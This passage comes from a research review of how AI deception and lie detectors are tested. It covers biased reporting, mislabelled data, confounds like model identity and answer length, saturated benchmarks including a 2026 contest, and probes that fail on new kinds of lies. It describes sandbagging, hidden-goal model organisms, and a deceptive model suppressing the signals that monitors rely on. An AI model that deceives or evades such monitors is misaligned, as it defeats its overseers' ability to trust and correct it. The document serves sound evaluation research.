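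Corrections therefore depend on assumptions about how the selection happened. Saidi and colleagues assumed that accuracy grows with data along a particular curve, and that teams don't publish results below a certain cutoff. From the published studies, they estimated that models could identify autism from brain scans with at most 87% accuracy (range 80% to 93%). A later study of 1,026 people reported 75%. Their estimates for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, however, agreed with later large studies.

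Reading a single paper closely doesn't help much either. Luo and colleagues gave a language model papers from the two AI research systems. Half of the papers had a known fault, such as leaked test data or selective reporting. The model judged 51% of the papers correctly from the text alone, about as well as guessing, and 74% when it also had the code and the logs of every experiment. Liu and colleagues cite figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from a later version of the study. The logs may be the only record of how many detectors a team tried and how the unreported ones scored.

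### Critics also select

Negative results can be published, especially when they overturn a well-known claim. Schaeffer and colleagues list several refutations of prominent papers. In one, the privacy method from a prize-winning ICML 2022 paper turned out to be no more private than a naive baseline. They also describe a researcher who traced the advantage of a new training method to a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a publication. They acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal, and several of the refutations they list are their own.

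Lie-detection research contains many negative results. Cooney and colleagues published probe scores close to chance, *AgentDecept* reports low catch rates for its own probes, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that their catch rate was unstable. In AI safety, showing that a safeguard fails is a useful finding, so these researchers have less reason than a vendor to hide a failure.

The same incentive can make critics too pessimistic. If a critic retested the 20 equally good detectors on 400 new cases each and reported only the lowest score, the expected result would be 76.3%, as far below their true score as the winner's score was above it. Critics also choose which work to test. McGreivy and Hakim mostly reran highly cited articles on simple problems, and a paper in which all ten results held up would have attracted less attention. Some critics also have commercial interests. Several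 of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, as the paper discloses.

Readers can also interpret a sound negative result too broadly. Hollinsworth and colleagues' newer probe did well on most of the tested models that deny a trained behaviour, so it would have been too pessimistic to treat Cooney and colleagues' result as applying to all probes.

Selective reporting by researchers can either reduce or increase the bias caused by selective publication. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) considers journals that prefer statistically significant results and researchers who adjust their analyses to get them. When journals are very selective, the unadjusted results they publish are mostly large overestimates. A researcher who adjusts an analysis to make a nearly significant result significant adds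 a smaller estimate to the published record, which can bring the average closer to the truth. Cai and colleagues estimate that such adjustments may have offset up to 54% of the publication bias in research on behavioural nudges, but increased it by 27% in research on development aid. They also note that editors may favour either expected or surprising results, so the direction of the bias can differ between fields.

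The score reported in the paper that introduces a detector is still very probably biased upwards on balance. The detector's inventors gain from a high score and control most of the choices that affect it, and far more papers propose methods than retest them. Nobody has measured how large this bias is for detectors. When a test has several hundred real and several hundred harmless cases, picking the variant with the highest score probably adds no more than a few points through luck. Choosing favourable test data can add much more, and using a larger sample of the same data won't reduce that bias.

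Figures in a paper written to show that detectors fail may well be biased downward. This doesn't cancel out the upward bias in inventors' figures, because the two biases affect different numbers. If an inventor reports a catch rate of 90% and a critic reports 60%, a lab has no particular reason to expect 75%, because the two may have tested the detector on different kinds of lie.

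## Whether the test labels measure the right thing

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) depends on which test cases the researchers labelled as positive. An inventor and a critic who test a detector on different kinds of lie both assume that their test sets contain lies, often without anyone having established it. If the labels are wrong, even a precise TPR measures something other than how often the detector catches lies. More test cases, an exact rerun or a well-tuned baseline won't fix this, because they all use the same labels.

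Suppose a team is testing a detector of false answers. If tired annotators mislabel some answers in no particular pattern, the labels contain random error. If the team saves money by labelling an answer false whenever its wording differs from a reference answer, the labels are a biased proxy, because the team will consistently mark correct answers in unusual words as false. Even with perfect labels, the data may contain a confound, a feature that happens to correlate with the label. For example, if all the false answers came from one model and all the true ones from another, a detector could score well by recognising which model wrote the text. Lies are also hard to label because researchers disagree about what a model must believe or want before a false statement counts as a lie.

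### Random errors

Random label errors usually make a detector look worse than it is. Let a be the share of cases labelled real that are in fact harmless, and b the share of cases labelled harmless that are in fact real. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Cooney and colleagues checked the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies by language models. The builders of that part asked models multiple-choice questions about dangerous science, first in neutral versions and then with a warning that a correct answer would help the user make a weapon. If a model answered correctly in the neutral versions but wrongly after the warning, they labelled the wrong answer a lie.

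Cooney and colleagues used a model that doesn't refuse harmful questions to review these labels for one tested model, Llama 3.3 70B. The reviewing model's labels differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. Errors in the answer key seem to explain part of the difference, because the reviewing model flagged the correct answer as wrong, ambiguous or missing in about 30% of the questions. When the key is wrong, a model that switches to the true answer gets a "lie" label.

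If every disagreement were a random label error, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.5, or 0.765. It would appear to miss 34% of the lies and falsely flag 13% of the honest answers. The real effect may be smaller, since the reviewing model also makes mistakes. But large revisions are not unusual. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) changed about a quarter of their lie labels after GPT-5 reviewed them.

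Label errors also limit how low a false positive rate (FPR) a test can confirm. If one in 1,000 cases labelled harmless is actually harmful, a perfect detector will seem to have an FPR of 0.1%. The test therefore can't confirm an FPR of 0.02%, which a team with a million transcripts a day might need.

According to the formula, random label errors shrink every detector's lead over guessing by the same factor, so they add noise but don't favour any detector. But a biased proxy can reverse the detectors' ranking.

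### Word overlap as a stand-in for truth

Hallucination detectors flag false answers to factual questions. Researchers often test them against labels from ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common version, ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order. If P is that sequence's share of the answer and R is its share of the reference, the score is 2PR ÷ (P + R). An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as false.

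Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One word of six matches, so P is 1/6 and R is 1. The score is 0.29, so this correct answer gets the label "false". If the reference is "the Battle of Hastings" and the model answers "the Battle of Stamford Bridge", P is 3/5 and R is 3/4. The score is 0.67, so this wrong answer gets the label "true". In the study, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

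The researchers compared ROUGE with a prompted judge, GPT-4o mini, by having three people assess each of 200 answers. People agreed with about 40% of ROUGE's "false" labels and 74% of the judge's. Both methods caught about 96% of the answers that people considered false. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

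The researchers then scored six detectors on three sets of questions, once with each kind of label. The answers came from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Perplexity measures how improbable a model found its own words, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. Eigenscore and eRank look for patterns in the model's activations. The average AUROCs were:

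| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

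The perplexity detector had the largest single drop, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to one set of questions. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the new score. Dividing by the old score gives 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, since the detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

On Llama's answers, three of the six detectors scored higher with the judge's labels than with ROUGE labels. With ROUGE labels, eRank narrowly led on Llama and Eigenscore led on Mistral, but with the judge's labels, semantic entropy led on both. A lab that had chosen a detector from the ROUGE results would probably have chosen badly.

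Answer length explains much of the change. Eigenscore's output correlated with answer length at more than 0.8 on both models, and ROUGE tends to label long answers false, so Eigenscore's measured performance rose because it detected length. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which added no information, the AUROC on one set of questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

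The judge's labels contain errors too. Random errors as common as those in the human study would have lowered a true AUROC of 0.852 to about 0.75, so errors of that kind cannot explain a fall to 0.584. But the judge's errors may be biased rather than random. The researchers also counted refusals as hallucinations, although a model that refuses to answer has not made anything up.

Length remained informative even with the judge's labels, because false answers tended to be longer. In a version of the test where the models saw a few example answers first, the researchers used the average length of several answers to the same question as a detector. On Mistral, it had an AUROC of 0.713 and beat every more complex detector except semantic entropy, which scored 0.732. On Llama, it scored 0.721, but four of the five more complex detectors did better, the best reaching 0.784. Length is therefore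 a serious baseline for hallucination detectors, though it doesn't always match the best of them.

### A lie detector that recognised the model

A test can have correct labels and still be confounded. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from text alone. They converted texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text, and trained probes on them to separate deceptive texts from honest ones. In a test that mixed texts from different models, the probes had a recall of 89%. When the sandbagged and honest texts came from the same model, recall fell to 2%. The 95% confidence intervals, 82% to 94% and 0% to 8%, are too far apart for sampling error to explain the difference.

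Having the same model write both sets of answers can expose a probe that detects writing style instead of sandbagging. Suppose model A wrote all the sandbagged answers and model B all the honest ones, and A often writes numbered lists while B rarely does. A probe that detects numbered lists would classify nearly all the answers correctly. If A wrote both sets, numbered lists would be about equally common in each, and the same probe would do no better than chance. A probe that detected sandbagging would do equally well in both tests.

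Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues also gave the probes honest texts from two different models. The probes distinguished the two models' texts with high accuracy, although none of the texts were deceptive. A lab usually monitors one model at a time, so it should expect a result much closer to the 2% than to the 89%.

They found a similar confound in trusted monitoring, in which a model the developer trusts rates how suspicious another model's work looks. The ratings largely tracked whether answers were wrong, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. Sandbagged answers are usually wrong, so such a monitor can do well in a test even if it can't distinguish a model hiding its ability from one that is bad at the task. To rule this out, a test has to compare sandbagged wrong answers with honest mistakes.

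*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes an alternative, which is to check how consistent a model is across contexts by asking it the same question in several ways. This method needs no access to the model's internals. It had a recall of 67% at a 5% false positive rate. That is evidence of a real signal, but the false positive rate is far too high for a search for rare cases.

Instructions to lie, a source of data leakage, can also confound probes that read activations only over the reply. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers inserted replies that made no claim and so could not be lies. Probes that read the activations over these replies could still identify which instructions the model had received. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that several lie-detection probes track concepts that merely accompany lies, and that these probes often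 fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

### Whether the test cases contain deception

Tighter controls would not settle what a deception detector ought to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate one. Their argument has four steps:

1. The detector has to catch strategic deception, in which an AI system deliberately causes someone to believe something false in order to achieve an outcome.
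2. Whether a case is strategic deception depends on what the system believes and wants.
3. In many existing test cases, a reflex, role-play or a changed belief could explain the behaviour instead.
4. Researchers therefore can't label those cases with confidence, so a score on them can't validate a deception detector.

The first step excludes much of what people might call deception. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users misleads them, but its developer can measure the flattery and train it away. Developers need a detector more for strategic deception, because a model that deceives strategically may behave well whenever it detects a test.

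For the second step, Smith and colleagues use a practical definition of belief, under which a system believes something to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does. An observer who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants things such as food or safety, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its words, so observers have nothing else to check those words against.

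The third step relies on case studies. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened.

Role-play may explain some of the replies that count as dishonest in MASK, a set of honesty tests. One prompt casts the model as an agent who guards a secret facility and has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing a novel, describing its own posture and voice. MASK's rules would still label that reply dishonest. When the researchers asked the model what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. In the test with the weapons warning, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan, which is hardly an attempt to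 deceive.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, to show how a prompt might change a belief. They found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, so the claim may have been sincere. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told to stop role-playing.

Anyone who accepts the first step will find the second hard to dispute. The third is less secure, because a few case studies can't show how many test cases have the problem, and the number may differ between models. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, asking a model whether a prompt looks realistic may also suggest to it that the prompt isn't. Later evidence supports them, however. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying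 about.

Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can yet test whether current detectors would work on strategic deception, which makes low scores as hard to interpret as high ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues had this problem with a model trained to underperform at maths. Their probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model's denials, but 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They argue that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming, in which case its denials are not lies. A second method of reading the model's activations supported this, so they may well be right. But correcting only the labels that lower a detector's score would inflate its results.

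### Workarounds and replies

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around the problem. They consider them valuable but insufficient:

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect any statement the model believes is false, whatever its motive | Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
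| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is usually unambiguous | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers know which belief they tried to instil | The training sometimes fails, and a model trained not to confess is harder to check |
| Study agents doing realistic work | Their actions can contradict their words | There are more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings |
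| Develop detectors on simple cases and hope they generalise | This has often worked in machine learning | Without examples of strategic deception, nobody can confirm that it has worked |

Smith and Angelou had made a related argument in an earlier essay, *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025). Readers replied in the comments that useful work need not wait for a solution. One argued that models seem to store simple facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", in a form that researchers can find, so a detector could catch a model that states the opposite of a fact it believes. If strategic deception always involves such lies, a model that never sets off the detector is not deceiving strategically.

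Smith doubted that all beliefs are as easy to find as facts about Paris. A model's belief that a safeguard is adequate, for instance, may take a very different form. He also pointed out that a model could mislead people by telling them what they want to hear, regardless of whether it is true. The final step of the sketch therefore fails, because strategic deception could still be present when a detector flags nothing. The more modest proposal still works for plain facts. Researchers can ask a model neutrally and in several wordings what it believes, then test whether a detector flags statements that contradict those answers.

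A model's beliefs about itself are harder to check that way. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, and four of its answers were false confessions, including one about having a hidden objective. They also describe a circularity in any test of lie detectors. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose, and those may be easier to detect than the lies that worry developers most.

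### Detecting something correlated with lying

A detector might be useful even if it never detects deception itself. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors can be one auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. Detecting something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour, is enough for the weak hope. One argument for accepting this is that developers ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Another is that a model might not be aware enough of a harmful goal to report it, so even a perfect lie detector could miss the goal.

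A detector that relies on a correlation is useful only if the correlation still holds where a lab uses the detector. Model identity closely tracked sandbagging in the mixed test, but it would be useless to a lab that monitors a single model. Answer length is more plausibly linked to false answers, since a model that starts with an error may go on to elaborate it, but that link could weaken if a developer trained the model to be brief. A strategically deceptive model could also break a correlation on purpose by suppressing the signal that gives it away.

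A lab can check whether a correlate works without settling what a model believes, if it labels the behaviour it wants to catch. In *AgentDecept*, an automated auditor compares an agent's report with the record of what the agent did, and labels the report deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the actions or the outcome. A report that honestly describes a failure is not labelled deceptive, and the agent's intentions don't affect the label. The researchers keep cases the auditor can't decide separate from the honest ones. The auditor can make mistakes, but Smith and colleagues' argument doesn't undermine a catch rate based on these labels, because the rate doesn't depend on any claim about beliefs.

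Such a rate could help a lab decide which transcripts to read, but it could not support a claim that a model has no hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues defend the strong hope by arguing that one harmful action may be a mistake that won't recur, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. A detector of misleading reports can find the action but can't show whether it was a mistake or came from a harmful goal.

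## Saturated benchmarks and performance on new data

A test with reliable labels can still be so easy that almost any detector does well on it. A benchmark, a standard test that many teams use, is saturated when so many methods score near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. A near-perfect score on a saturated benchmark may reflect an easy test more than a good detector.

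Suppose 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark are crude factual errors and the other five are subtle. One detector catches only the crude lies, and another also catches four of the subtle ones. They score 95% and 99%, a difference of only four points. But if half the lies in a lab's own traffic were subtle, the first detector would catch 50% of all lies and the second 90%.

As scores approach the maximum, noise accounts for more of the remaining differences between detectors. If 2% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.98, so a team that reports 0.99 has probably fitted its detector to some of the labelling errors or been lucky.

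The mix of easy and hard cases can also determine which detector ranks first. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) prompted Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, to conceal answers it knew, and sorted the lies by how confidently the model gave its wrong answer. A detector that used only the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.99 on the least confident lies and 0.68 on the most confident. A detector that read the model's activations stayed near 0.95 at all confidence levels. A benchmark made up of low-confidence lies would rank the output-only detector first, although it is much worse at catching confident ones. The experiment covered one model and one way of making it lie.

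### The July 2026 lie-detection contest

In July 2026, 19 teams entered detectors in Aletheia's Quest, a contest with a $50,000 prize pool. The detectors had to find lies told by three families of open-weight models, including versions given extra training to make them lie. According to the organisers' announcement, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams produced the datasets, and hidden datasets would determine the final ranking.

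During the contest, teams could see how they scored on two other datasets, called Iris and Notus. The account of those scores comes from a competitor, EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month before another team overtook it on the last day. The figures are leaderboard scores, but the explanations for them are the group's own. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three model families:

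| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' simple prompted judge | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| EleutherAI's text-based method | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| Organisers' mean-activation probe | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI's method with access to model internals | 0.987 | 0.903 |

On Notus, the simple judge scored between 0.53 and 0.61 depending on the model family, not far above guessing. On Iris, it scored so high that there was almost no room for improvement. Anyone with only the Iris results would have concluded that EleutherAI's text-based method, the product of a month's work, improved on a simple prompt by just 0.005, when the gain on Notus was 0.329. The Iris gain is also too small to distinguish from noise, because an AUROC of 0.96 measured on 200 lies and 200 honest answers has a standard error of about 0.01.

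Iris was not saturated for every method. The organisers' probe scored 0.950 on answers from Qwen models but 0.475 on those from Nemotron. Iris could therefore still show that this probe was unreliable, but it couldn't rank good text-based detectors. The simple judge ranked the Iris answers well, but its yes-or-no verdicts were much less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.821.

EleutherAI suspects that the judge did well because many of the lies concerned well-known facts. In the examples the organisers released for development, one of the lies was that Somalia is a type of pasta. A judge can catch this without any insight into the model that produced it, by checking the claim against its own knowledge and assuming that the other model has that knowledge too.

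The group tested this idea on a separate set of 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B appears to give the same reply to every trivia question, that it doesn't know the answer. For half the questions, earlier tests had shown that Gemma always answered correctly, so the reply was false. The replies contained no clue, yet three judge models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among only the questions a judge could answer, or only those it couldn't, its performance was indistinguishable from chance. This method depends on the judge and Gemma knowing the same things. When the false denials were about the model itself and had no outside factual answer, the judges did no better than guessing.

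EleutherAI's scores on Iris and Notus probably benefited from selection, because two researchers and their coding agents tried around 290 versions of their detectors, and teams could submit to the leaderboard every half hour. The group noticed that two submissions a few thousandths apart on the leaderboard could behave very differently on a new kind of deception, so it assembled its own collection of 28 varied datasets. That is a sensible way to choose between detectors once a benchmark is nearly saturated.

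The hidden test had ten datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning method among those with access to model internals scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. A lab would have dropped this general approach if it had judged it by the organisers' self-evaluation baseline, which averaged only 0.513 on Iris and Notus. Al Zami and colleagues' own detector would have come 16th of 30, behind a supervised probe. On the benchmark they used to develop it, the detector had ranked lies better than a supervised probe on all four models, although both were near chance on one.

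### Performance on unfamiliar lies

A detector can do well on a difficult benchmark and still fail on lies that differ from those in its training data. This difference between the training data and the data a detector is later used on is called distribution shift. The easiest way to measure its effect is to train a detector on some kinds of lies and test it on others.

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a model acted as a public relations representative. In another, they told a chess-playing model it would be deleted if it played too well. To find lies, they asked each model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for second answers that contradicted the first. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

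In one experiment, Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned to recognise their own lies, with half the lie types used for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, hardly better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Random errors in the remaining labels are unlikely to explain a gap this large, because they would have lowered the 0.95 as well. Systematic errors could explain part of it, since a detector can learn mistakes in one set of labels that don't recur in the next.

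Hopkins and colleagues couldn't use the same experiment to tell whether fine-tuning would help a larger model, Qwen3-235B, because it already had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting, which left little room for improvement.

Linear probes show a similar gap. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. Probes trained on part of the dataset they were tested on had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe, which follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design, averaged 0.689. Its scores ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the model had to persuade someone of a falsehood to 0.374 on a test of lying under pressure.

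In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. The probe scored 0.874 when a model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it first reported the trade, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed. Probes trained on the target data scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The loss on new data therefore ranged from modest to nearly total, even though all the data came from the same collection of deception tests.

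Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is the broadest public test of this kind. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 labelled lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. The datasets vary in what the model lies about, such as general knowledge or its own abilities, and in whether a prompt or its training leads it to lie. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions have balanced accuracies close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. A language-model judge performs best overall.

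The judge fails on the hardest dataset, in which models deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions that they can answer in other contexts. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B has an AUROC of 0.12 there, which means it scores an honest answer as more suspicious than a lie about 88% of the time. A probe trained the same way on a middle layer of the model usually scores these lies as more suspicious than honest answers, but it flags none of them at the 1% threshold. Al Zami and colleagues also tested six detectors with a more favourable threshold, set to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. No detector caught more than 47% of any model's lies at that threshold.

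### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to make sure that their test models believed the opposite of what they said. They built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to show a fault so that researchers can test detection. The models had seven hidden behaviours between them, including inventing citations, doing badly at maths in English, and assuming that the user was a woman.

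For each behaviour, the team wrote a prompt describing it and collected answers from a Qwen model that followed the prompt. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The team then removed the prompt from the corrected transcripts and trained the model on them, so that the behaviour would persist without it. The trained models reasoned openly about the behaviour before answering but denied it in their answers.

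Cooney and colleagues checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded any conversation in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. That check alone is weak, because the training transcripts contained such reasoning and a model might have learned to repeat it. They therefore also gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. For example, a model trained to assume a female user had to translate a first-person sentence into French, where some word endings reveal the speaker's gender.

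On these tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.5 27B used the trained gender 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B used it 78% of the time. A comparable model from Liars' Bench did so 49% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, the models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so. No model needed to reach 100%, since a good answer could sometimes avoid the subject. These results are much better evidence of a belief than a repeated denial, but they cover only the gender and maths models.

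The team then compared three detectors on these models and on ordinary Qwen models that had received prompts to lie about trivia. One was the linear probe whose threshold they had corrected. Another probe read the activations as the model answered the question "did you lie?". The third detector asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each answer and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of the replies. The medians were:

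| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which the team had set on ordinary chat answers and which didn't suit the new conversations. At that threshold the linear probe was nearly useless, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means that its catch rate was only four percentage points above its false positive rate. But it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not (AUROC 0.75). A lab could choose a better threshold if it had labelled examples of the new kind, but it wouldn't have them when looking for a hidden goal it has never seen.

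GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the models' reasoning as well as their answers, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly an artefact of how they verified the models' beliefs. Their check keeps only the lies where the model reveals its belief in its reasoning, which are the easiest for a judge that reads the reasoning to catch. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals its belief in its reasoning for 60 of them. The check removes the other 40. If the judge catches 50 of the remaining 60, its measured catch rate is 83%, but if it would catch none of the 40 removed lies, its catch rate on all 100 is 50%.

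The trivia results suggest that the judge depends on that reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60 on four older models that don't write out their reasoning, and at least 0.74 on every other model. A wrong answer to a trivia question could be an honest mistake, so without the reasoning the judge had little basis for confidently calling it a lie. The older models are also less capable, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

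Cooney and colleagues did not train any model to evade the detectors, so the detectors could perform worse against a model that had learned to evade them.

### Why detectors fail on new lies

Some of the failures could come from narrow training data, such as only lies about simple facts. More varied examples should then help, but in Hopkins and colleagues' experiment, combining more datasets did not improve performance on unseen lie types, and most of the gain came from the first 400 examples. When Cooney and colleagues trained their linear probe with more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

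Other results are more encouraging. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all the Liars' Bench datasets except the one they tested it on. Its average AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was about 0.92, excluding the set of false denials about dangerous questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 28 families of examples, most of them conversations with a follow-up question such as whether the assistant had answered accurately. Their probe succeeded on most of the models that deny a trained behaviour, whereas Cooney and colleagues' best probes had a median AUROC of 0.75.

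In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the reasoning removed, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones. The probe used a threshold from its own training distribution, which makes the result more impressive than a high AUROC alone. But the lies came from one model and the honest answers from the other, so some other difference between the models could have contributed.

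The improvement may not come from more varied data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a larger probe and a different way of scoring answers, and their simpler method, which needs no training data, did about as well. A test that changed only the training data would be more informative.

Training on more examples of familiar lies can improve a detector. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 examples raised the AUROC of a detector that reads only the reply from 0.698 to 0.863. Detectors that read activations gained about 0.05, and making them larger didn't reduce the remaining errors. A lab can expect such gains where its model's lies resemble the training examples. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a lie detector that sent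 suspicious answers to trusted reviewers while a model was being trained. Undetected deception fell from 34% with a model of one billion parameters to 14% with one of 405 billion, but the method was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the data it had to check.

The evidence that detectors learn surface cues is stronger. The Liars' Bench probe had an AUROC of 0.12, which is far below chance. To score that low, a detector must respond to a real feature that has the opposite meaning in the new data. For example, a probe trained on confident false statements might treat an admission of ignorance as a sign of honesty. It would then rank false claims of ignorance as the most honest answers. EleutherAI tested five linear probes on its varied datasets, and each probe showed a statistically significant reversal on at least one dataset.

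Natarajan and colleagues found a possible example of such a cue. They told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flagged its truthful reply about the 737 MAX as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may respond when a model departs from what its role calls for, which would normally involve dishonesty but in this case meant telling the truth.

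Detectors can also pick up on wording. In the hardest Liars' Bench dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are claims not to know something. A rule that only checks whether a reply makes such a claim, without reading any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that used exactly the same sentence. Their three main detectors based on honest and deceptive role-play did no better than randomly chosen directions in Llama's activations. A detector built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer did better. It separated identically worded lies from honest answers on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

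In Hopkins and colleagues' study, surface cues also explain which detectors worked on new data. A detector trained on one kind of case where models falsely claimed to be unable to do something also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The similarity of the settings predicted success better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

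Yoo and Skapars provide more direct evidence. They identified 100 main patterns of variation in the activations from their training data and looked for a subset that would detect new lies. Restricting probes to between eight and 15 of these patterns, on average, raised the AUROC from 0.706 to about 0.93 on the insider trading reports and from 0.606 to about 0.83 on deliberate underperformance. The training data therefore contained a useful signal, but the ordinary probe had relied on other patterns. Yoo and Skapars found the right subset using labelled examples of the new lies, which a lab facing an unknown kind of lie would not have. When a language model chose the patterns using only the role-playing data, the probes achieved 78% of the possible gain on the insider trading reports and 25% on underperformance.

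Models may also have no single internal signal of lying. Natarajan and colleagues trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and concealment. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, averaged 0.721 on the ten datasets, only slightly above the standard probe's 0.689. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

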